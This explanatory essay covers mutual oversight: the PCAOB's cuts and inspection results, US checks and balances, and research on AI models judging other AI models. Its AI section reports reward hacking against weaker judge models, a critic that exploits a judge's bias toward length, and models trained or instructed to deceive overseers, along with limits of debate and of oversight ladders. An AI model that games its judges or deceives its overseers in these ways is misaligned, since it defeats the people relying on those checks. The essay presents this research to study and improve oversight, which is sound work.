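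In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% to $362 million, and CFO Dive reports that it also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. In November the PCAOB approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, about 12% less than in 2025, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Atkins has called the SEC's oversight "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the board has over audit firms (quoted in King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026).

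Penalties have fallen since Williams left as chair. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases about audits in 2025 before Williams left and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity 2025 Year in Review*. The board imposed more than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in fines under Williams. A departing chair may hurry to finish cases, which would exaggerate the drop.

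Inspections continue, and the results have improved considerably. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support the opinion, as reported by Ho and Flook (2026) in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
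| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so these rates are not estimates for all of a firm's audits. It is unclear whether auditors have improved or inspectors have become more lenient. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that the four largest firms' combined rate would have been 14% to 17% if they had kept improving at their earlier pace. He puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at one in 14,000.

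Kramer also noticed that the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 dated two in May, PwC's in June and EY's in late July. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one, so he suspects some of them persuaded the board to remove findings, though he admits this is speculation. Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. The law keeps the whole process confidential, including whether officials with past ties to a firm recused themselves.

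Some evidence suggests that leniency does not explain the low rate. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the four firms' combined rate was 12% in 2020, so a low figure is not unprecedented. The rates had also begun to fall under Williams, whom nobody accused of leniency towards auditors. Inspectors still found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That figure would be hard to explain if inspectors had a general order to be lenient with auditors, but it does not rule out favours to the largest firms.

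Planted errors could help settle the question, as they did for journal reviewers. Someone could give the same working papers, with known faults, to inspectors trained under the old board and to others trained under the new one. Without such a test, outsiders can't tell from a fall in the number of faults found whether audits have improved or inspections have got worse.

The next inspection results may be even harder to compare. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' systems of quality control instead of "a handful of audits in isolation". He argues, correctly, that inspectors can't learn much about a whole firm from a small sample that they did not choose at random. But Deloitte's opinion on Andersen was also about a system of quality control. In PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, the speaker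 supports more attention to these systems but hesitates to abandon reviews of single audits, which may have done the most to improve auditing.

In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to have an outsider evaluate their quality controls, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026). If both changes go ahead, inspectors will rely more on the firms' own systems, and fewer outsiders will examine those systems.

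An elected government is entitled to decide that audit regulation costs too much, and the SEC has used powers that Congress and the Supreme Court gave it. But those powers let one body choose the inspectors' superiors, set their budget and review their findings. The SEC therefore has more ways to weaken the PCAOB than withholding money, which is how audit firms could weaken the old Public Oversight Board.

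Two groups outside this line of command could find out what happened to the 2025 inspections. Companies' audit committees can ask their auditors for the draft findings, which the auditors are free to give them. Kramer thinks Congress could also demand the documents and question officials under oath. He says that congressional oversight of the PCAOB has been weak for many years, but that a change of party control or a rise in the number of companies correcting their accounts might revive it.

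## The record of separated powers in government

Governments have tried mutual checking for longer than auditors have, and with more at stake. Many constitutions divide power among a legislature that makes laws, an executive that carries them out and courts that decide cases. The people who designed the American system knew that dividing the work doesn't by itself make the branches check each other.

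### Separate jobs and mutual control

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French judge and philosopher Montesquieu warned that there is no liberty when the same person or body makes the laws and carries them out, and he wrote that power should check power. *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (Waldron, 2013) treats these as two principles. The first gives each branch its own job, and the second gives each branch some control over what the others do, such as a veto. A country could follow only the first, with a legislature that passes laws and an executive that enforces them, but neither able to stop the other from doing its job badly.

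Separating lawmaking from enforcement can restrain legislators without an overseer. Waldron takes from John Locke the argument that legislators who must live under their own laws have a selfish reason not to pass oppressive ones. This fails if they also control enforcement, because they can then exempt themselves. Waldron admits that this restraint is imperfect even when the jobs are separate, since a fanatic may accept the burden and a law may single out a group to which no legislator belongs.

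James Madison needed both principles to defend the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays. Critics complained that the Constitution mixed the branches' powers. In number 47, Madison agreed that putting all the powers in the same hands was tyranny, but replied that Montesquieu had not meant to deny the branches a "partial agency" in one another's acts. In *Separation of Powers*, a review of a book by Cass Sunstein, Gargarella (2026) calls this overlap one of the period's main innovations.

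In Federalist No. 48, Madison argued that written limits on each branch, which he called "parchment barriers", would not hold. Pennsylvania had gone further and elected a Council of Censors to check whether its government had obeyed the state constitution. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found many violations, but Madison wrote in No. 50 that he knew of no case in which its findings had changed what the legislature did. He noted that some of the leading censors had served in the government they were reviewing, and that the council split into the same two parties on almost every question.

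In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison proposed relying on self-interest: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An ambitious senator wants the Senate to matter, and so will resist a president who takes over its powers, even if the senator cares nothing for the constitution. Each branch also needs the legal means to resist. Madison warned that officials whose salaries depend on another branch are independent in name only. The Public Oversight Board had the same problem when the audit firms refused to pay for its reviews.

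Madison called these checks "auxiliary precautions" and considered the government's dependence on the people the main control. The people are also the last guardians in one of Hurwicz's solutions.

### Who can stop whom in the United States

The table lists the main ways in which the three American branches can control one another.

| Who checks whom | Block | Remove | Fund | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
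| Congress checks the president | Refuse to pass laws or, in the Senate, to confirm officials | Impeach in the House, convict in the Senate | Approve or refuse spending | Hold hearings, demand documents |
| Congress checks the courts | Refuse to confirm judges, limit which cases courts hear | Impeach and convict judges | Set budgets, but not cut judges' pay | Rewrite laws after a ruling |
| President checks Congress | Veto bills | No power | Veto spending bills | No formal power |
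| President checks the courts | Choose nominees, pardon offenders | No power | Veto their budget | No formal power |
| Courts check Congress | Refuse to apply unconstitutional laws | No power | No power | Judge whether laws are constitutional |
| Courts check the president | Order officials to stop | No power | No power | Judge whether actions are lawful |

The House and Senate also check each other, since a bill must pass both. Every branch can therefore do something to each of the others, as in the full web of three inspectors. But several of these checks are weaker than they look:

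- **Courts wait for a lawsuit.** They can act only if someone with a legal stake in the matter sues, and they rely on the executive to carry out their orders.
- **Removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate.** A president with 34 loyal senators out of 100 is safe. The House has impeached three presidents, and the Senate has convicted none.
- **Each house disciplines its own members.** Nobody else can remove them before the next election.
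- **Congress often needs the executive's help to investigate it.** If an official ignores a demand for documents, Congress can ask for a prosecution, but the prosecutors work for the president.
- **Congress can't easily take back power that it has given away.** It once wrote laws that let it cancel the executive's later decisions without the president's agreement. It had passed nearly 300 such provisions in 50 years when the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1983. Congress now needs a new law, which the president can veto, and 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to uphold the veto.

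Modern states add audit offices, ombudsmen and election commissions to the three branches, and these need checking too. In *Conceptualizing Accountability* (1999), the political scientist Andreas Schedler considers having such agencies answer to one another, so that the chain of overseers need not continue upwards. He divides accountability into answerability, or having to explain what one has done, and enforcement. These correspond roughly to detection and sanction. Agencies that check one another can easily have plenty of answerability but little enforcement. Pennsylvania's censors, for example, could describe violations but had no power to punish them.

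### When the branches want the same thing

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, by the economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini (1997), analyses when competition between branches of government helps voters. In its model, politicians can take public money for themselves, and voters can respond only by refusing to re-elect them. Splitting power between a president and a legislature can leave voters worse off if each can spend without the other's consent, because both then take from the same tax revenue.

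Voters gain if two branches of government want different things and neither can act alone. Suppose the president decides how much tax to raise and the legislature decides how to spend it. If the legislature would keep any surplus for itself, the president gains nothing by raising extra money, and so keeps taxes down. The benefit disappears if the two agree to share the surplus.

Outsiders can also pay for agreement. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik (2013) point out in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that politicians who can take little for themselves are cheaper for a rich minority to bribe. They offer this as one reason voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia approved constitutions that gave their presidents more power.

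Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes (2006) argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* that parties have largely removed the conflict between branches that Madison relied on. Madison expected senators to defend the Senate, but a senator's career now depends more on the party, and a senator from the president's party usually gains when the president succeeds. They argue that the branches compete when different parties control them, and that this competition can nearly disappear when one party controls them all. Party loyalty then works like tacit collusion between the branches, although it can be open.

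The evidence is mixed but mostly supports the view that Congress checks the executive less when one party controls both branches. David Mayhew (1991), in *Divided We Govern*, counted major investigations of the executive since 1946 and found about as many under single-party control as under divided control. In *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz studied a longer period with better measures of how much Congress investigated, and found that divided control led to more investigation. American parties have also become more disciplined since Mayhew's period, which would further weaken checking under single-party control.

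Members of the same party do sometimes check each other. From 1941 the Democratic senator Harry Truman led an investigation of waste in military contracts under a Democratic president. In 2022 Conservative members of the British parliament forced out two Conservative prime ministers within four months, partly because they feared losing their own seats. Party loyalty is weakest when a leader threatens the members' own interests, which may be too late to protect the public.

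Levinson and Pildes would give the minority party more power to investigate. Germany already does this by letting a quarter of its parliament's members demand a committee of inquiry. In Britain, a member of the opposition chairs the committee that examines public spending. Such rules give the job of detecting problems to people who want to find them, although the majority still decides what to do about them.

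### Presidents and parliaments

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who wants citizens to be free from anyone's unchecked power, favours parliamentary government. Under this system, a majority of the legislature can dismiss the prime minister at any time, without proving an offence or waiting for an election. This is much easier than impeachment. The system also settles many of the deadlocks that worried Hobbes, because a government that can't get its budget through parliament usually falls.

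In a presidential system, the president and the legislature can stay in office and keep disagreeing. In autumn 2025, Congress failed to agree on spending and much of the US government closed for 43 days. Juan Linz (1990) argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* that such quarrels can bring down a democracy, since both branches can claim to speak for the voters and nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. José Antonio Cheibub (2007) replied in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* that presidential democracies have collapsed more often mainly because more of them followed military dictatorships. If Cheibub is right, deadlock is less dangerous than Hobbes thought, though still expensive.

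The parliamentary form has the opposite weakness. A prime minister with a large and obedient majority controls both the executive and the legislature, and much of the checking then falls to courts, auditors and journalists.

### Judges, auditors and radio stations

Rafael La Porta, Florencio López-de-Silanes and colleagues (2004), in *Judicial Checks and Balances*, compared the constitutions of 71 countries. Countries whose judges had secure positions and could strike down laws tended to have more economic and political freedom. But Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, measured judges' independence under the law separately from their independence in practice. Across 57 countries, only independence in practice went with faster economic growth, which fits Madison's remark about parchment.

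Comparisons between countries can't show that independent judges caused the freedom or the growth, since a government that respects its judges probably does other things well too. Brazil provides better evidence because its government used a lottery to choose whom to check.

In 2003 the Brazilian federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money, and publishing the results. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) compared mayors whose audit reports came out before the 2004 elections with mayors who were audited afterwards. Where auditors had found two cases of corruption, publishing the report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger in places with a local radio station, where voters were more likely to hear about the findings.

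*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), which Ferraz and Finan wrote with Eric Avis, compares municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action against the municipality's officials 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that most of the reduction came from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

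Stephan Litschig and Yves Zamboni found in *Judicial Presence and Rent Extraction* that having judges and prosecutors based in a town reduced the share of inspections that turned up waste or corruption by about 10%. Courts were not assigned to towns at random, but they usually sit in the largest town of a district, so the researchers compared those towns with equally large ones elsewhere that had no court.

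The Brazilian auditors could not punish a mayor. Their reports had an effect because voters, radio stations and courts, none of which the mayor controlled, could each act on them. But the 8% reduction in corruption was modest, and the auditors answered to a federal government that was not itself subject to the audit lottery.

### Do checks fail one at a time?

If checks failed independently, a country with courts, a legislature, a free press and elections would rarely lose all of them. Researchers have studied this with data from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate countries' institutions year by year.

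Yuko Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, studied the order in which institutions weakened as countries became less democratic. Legislatures and courts usually lost their hold on the executive first, then the media and civil society weakened, and elections weakened last. This suggests that the failures are connected. A leader who no longer fears the courts can pressure newspapers, and voters who hear less from newspapers find it harder to judge the leader.

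Recovery also seems to take several checks. In *What Halts Democratic Erosion?* (2021), Melis Laebens and Anna Lührmann studied Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where democracy declined for some years without collapsing. In each country, the decline stopped when pressure from civil society coincided with pressure from courts, legislators or rival politicians. They studied only three countries, which they chose because the decline had stopped.

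V-Dem's ratings may exaggerate how closely checks fail together, because an expert who has lost faith in a government may mark down all its institutions at once. But this bias would not easily explain the order in which the institutions decline.

### Seventeen inspectors general

Most large US government agencies have an inspector general, who looks for fraud and waste inside the agency and reports to both its head and Congress. The Washington Times (2025) traces the idea to the Watergate scandal of the 1970s. Inspectors general can investigate but can't punish anyone. Their offices also review the quality of one another's audits.

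A president may dismiss an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Congress added the requirement for detailed reasons in 2022, after President Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2020. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 of them. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that the dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet departments with inspectors general.

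Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to give them their jobs back, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She reasoned that Trump could give the 30 days' notice and dismiss them again, and that losing 30 days of work was not the irreparable harm needed to justify reinstating them.

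The court had found a violation but imposed no immediate sanction. Congress, which the notice rule was meant to serve, did little more. Two senior senators, the Republican Charles Grassley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, wrote to Trump about the missing reasons. But Republicans controlled both houses, and by June 2025 the Senate was moving ahead with Trump's nominees for two of the vacant posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Levinson and Pildes would predict this, though a single episode is weak evidence for a general theory.

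### The case for presidential control

An unelected watchdog also has power, and someone has to check it. The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is largely about who should do so. It concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces about 80 laws on competition and consumer protection. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these.

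On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, and built on its 2010 decision about the PCAOB, the audit regulator.

Chief Justice Roberts starts from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. In his view, commissioners who enforce the law use the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise, as Roberts had already argued in the PCAOB case, voters can't tell whom to hold responsible. He quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

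Roberts also denies that independent agencies are independent of politics. Protecting them from the president often just gives Congress more influence over them. William Humphrey, the commissioner behind the 1935 case, was hardly a neutral expert. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, describes him as a former congressman who seems to have got the job through party loyalty and who had close ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated.

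The FTC's powers strengthen this argument, because it writes rules, investigates companies for breaking them and judges some of the cases itself. This is close to the combination of powers Montesquieu warned against. In September 2025 the FTC won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. People who object to unchecked presidents have reason to object to an unchecked commission with these powers.

But the commissioners already faced several checks before the ruling. Presidents chose them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them for misconduct, Congress set their budget, and courts could overturn their decisions. Justice Sotomayor argued in her dissent that the limits on dismissal balanced presidential influence against the danger of agencies becoming political weapons. Removing those limits also weakens other safeguards. For example, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong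 to one party, but a president can now get around this rule by dismissing everyone from the other party and leaving the seats empty.

Sotomayor also disputed the history. The Constitution doesn't mention a general power to dismiss officials, and Congress had created independent agencies for more than a century with the agreement of over a dozen presidents. Roberts relied more on the first Congress, which in his view had settled in 1789 that the power belonged to the president.

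Gorsuch voted for the ruling but gives the strongest warning about it. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and those powers have now passed to the president. Gorsuch imagines a company that has fallen out of favour with the White House. It might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, but perhaps not if it also faced a new FTC rule against its trade practices, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for a new financial crime.

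Each agency could always make mistakes or abuse its powers on its own. Now one person can lead them all into the same mistake or abuse. Voters can see more clearly whom to blame, but they can act on that only every four years, and not at all against a president who can't run again.

### What remains independent

The ruling was only about the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Federal Reserve governors keep their protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not given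 Governor Lisa Cook a chance to argue her case.

The Court has only three justices appointed by Democratic presidents, so at least two Republican appointees must have joined the majority in *Cook*. Judges with life tenure can therefore rule against a president of the party that appointed them, which partly answers Levinson and Pildes. Sotomayor asked why only the agency that manages the money supply should have this protection, and the majority gave a mainly historical answer.

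Congress still has other ways to restrain the agencies. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could take back some of their powers, forbid them to act when too many seats are empty, or require more than a bare majority for a decision. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes would let the minority block decisions, but the commission might then do very little. Congress would have to pass any of these changes over a likely presidential veto.

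Lower officials may be the next to lose their protection from dismissal. The law professor Gillian Metzger, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), noticed that the majority made no exception for the rules that protect ordinary civil servants from arbitrary dismissal. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals against dismissal, had already accepted in March 2026 that the attorney general could dismiss immigration judges without restriction. A federal appeals court agreed in June to have all its judges review that decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The board's own members are among the officials who have probably lost their protection.

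The inspectors general may have a better case than Slaughter did. They investigate and report but don't make rules for companies or sue them, and Roberts left room for offices that only gather information. The law also lets a president dismiss an inspector general for any reason, as long as the president tells Congress the reason in advance. Their lawsuit had been waiting for the *Slaughter* decision, and in July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare to argue for a judgment without a trial. Back pay is among the remedies still open to the inspectors general.

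## Experiments with AI models that check other AI models

AI models produce far more text and code than people can read, so developers use other models to judge it. A judge model may mark answers in a test, review a program before anyone runs it, or score the attempts that a new model learns from. Judge models also make mistakes, and people can't read all their verdicts either. The judges therefore need checkers of their own, which leads to the same oversight regress that arises with human inspectors.

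AI models have particular trouble judging models better than themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to mark the answers of others. This judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, and rejected a right answer whenever it had got the question wrong. It therefore marked weaker models too generously and stronger models too harshly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), judges checked whether solutions to science problems had reached the right answer by a shortcut. Most of their errors were missed shortcuts, because they struggled with problems they could not solve themselves.

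A judge's mistakes do more harm when it is used to train a model. If a developer rewards a model for answers that the judge approves, the model learns to give whatever answers win approval, including wrong ones that the judge tends to accept. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The rewards kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, which a developer without an answer key would not have seen.

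### A ladder of overseers

In the hierarchical solution, people start with a weak model that they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, they trust the second model and use it to oversee a third, and so on. Every later judgment depends on the first model, where the chain of overseers ends.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this would work. They had models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or see through an opponent. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one it loses.

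When the final opponent was 400 points stronger than the first guard, the estimated chance of success was 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which villagers look for a hidden killer, and about 10% in each of two security games. It was 51.7% for judging debates, where random guessing would give 50%. The chances generally fell as the gap in strength grew.

A made-up game shows why extra steps help only up to a point. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either player's skill at the game. If the opponent at one step has *g* points more general ability than the guard, the guard's chance of winning is:

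1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*g* − 400)/400))

Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If the final opponent is 800 points above the first guard, the results are:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Adding steps makes each one easier but also adds more points where the ladder can fail. Four steps work best here, but the ladder still succeeds only one time in three. The best ladder would succeed 58% of the time with a total gap of 400 points, and 19% of the time with a gap of 1,200.

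Engels and colleagues used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o, and told them to misbehave. A model that misbehaves unprompted may act differently, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact percentages. They also treated the steps as independent, but if every model on the ladder shares a blind spot, a fault that gets past the first guard may get past all of them.

### Setting two models against each other

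In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a model is checked by another that is equally capable. The two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to recognise a mistake when a debater points it out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model says that one function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the argument by looking up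 the version number, without reading the rest of the program.

Debate fails if a dishonest debater can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but finding a divisor could take too long for any computer. Alice splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob, the other debater, knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If he has to pick one to challenge, he will be wrong nine times out of ten, and Alice can split the range he picks again in the next round.

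In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities instead of picking one claim. He can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns points in proportion to his error, so she gains little unless she knows something he has missed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with Alice this way using not much more computing than she does. The method still ends with a human judgment in the last round, but the person making it has only a small question to answer.

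An honest Alice can also lose if her argument is delicate. Bob can cast a little doubt on each of many claims, which makes the conclusion look doubtful if it needs all of them to be exactly right. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, which can survive small doubts about their parts. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do is stable because it holds unless at least a quarter of the favourable ones are flawed. If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the method rejects it. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could rule out a good deal of useful work.

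The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-authored the corrected version.

### Whether judges pick the right side

The theory assumes that a judge will recognise a good point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with statements about little-known topics in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single model that argued for one side, and their accuracy did not improve.

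That is a real gain, but judges who are wrong 42% of the time are still poor overseers. Debate did not consistently help weaker AI models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been due to chance.

People can also be persuaded by things unrelated to the facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, less logical, heavier in jargon, or more reliant on first impressions. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in an ordinary debate may be smaller. But training models to win debates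 would reward them for finding such tricks.

Debate seems to work best when the judge can test the debaters' claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges programming problems and logic puzzles, each with a stronger model's answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer and explained why. In three of five model pairings, the critic made the judge clearly more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

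In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

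Kenton and colleagues found that debate also reduces reward hacking. In their experiment, one copy of the model solved a problem and another argued that the solution was wrong. Each side earned points when the judge voted for it.

| How the model earned rewards | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge and a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

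The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic. This matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for it. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they did not train their models.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every time by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated faults. The mutual checking worked only after people had noticed the problem and changed the rules.

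### Scoring models against one another

Peer prediction rewards checkers whose reports help to predict other checkers' reports, without needing a judge to decide who is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to AI models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Suppose models A and B answer the same question. A small third model, the expert, estimates how likely B's answer is, then estimates again after reading A's answer. A's score is the natural logarithm of the second probability minus that of the first. If A's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, A scores 0.69, and if it lowers the probability to 10%, A scores −0.69. A and B then swap roles. The scoring doesn't require the right answer, because it depends only on how much one model's answer changes the estimated probability of the other's.

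Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the accuracy it had lost. The expert model had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better than the verdicts of an ordinary judge model with 7 billion.

They also compared how well the two methods distinguished honest models from models instructed to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size, and it worked better as the gap grew. If this holds for today's models, a weak overseer could oversee strong models better by comparing them with one another than by judging them directly.

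These results warrant caution. In the training experiment, only one of the four models whose answers the expert compared had instructions to deceive, so honest models were in the majority. The models were also small and old by current standards. Collusion between AI models is a recognised risk, but Qiu and colleagues' proof covers only models that deceive on their own. Honest models can also earn high scores for a mistake they share, like the inspectors with the faulty manual.

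### How alike different developers' models are

A developer might hope to avoid shared mistakes by using models from several companies. Kim and colleagues tested this by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both had answered wrongly. Looking only at errors matters because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

| Collection of test results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
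|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with another measure, called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

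CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, and when both were wrong they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. They would therefore agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near tie.

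Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unclear. The trend is a problem for mutual checking because people will rely on AI judges most when models are too capable for people to check, and those may be the models whose mistakes overlap most.

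### Judges that favour their own answers

All nine judges in Goel and colleagues' study also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

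Judges favour their own answers as well. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. On average, each judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight did this, including those whose answers were among the worst. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same tendency in models that judge descriptions of images, along with some preference for models from the same family. Self-preference was weak in GPT-4o and strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so choosing a judge carefully can reduce it.

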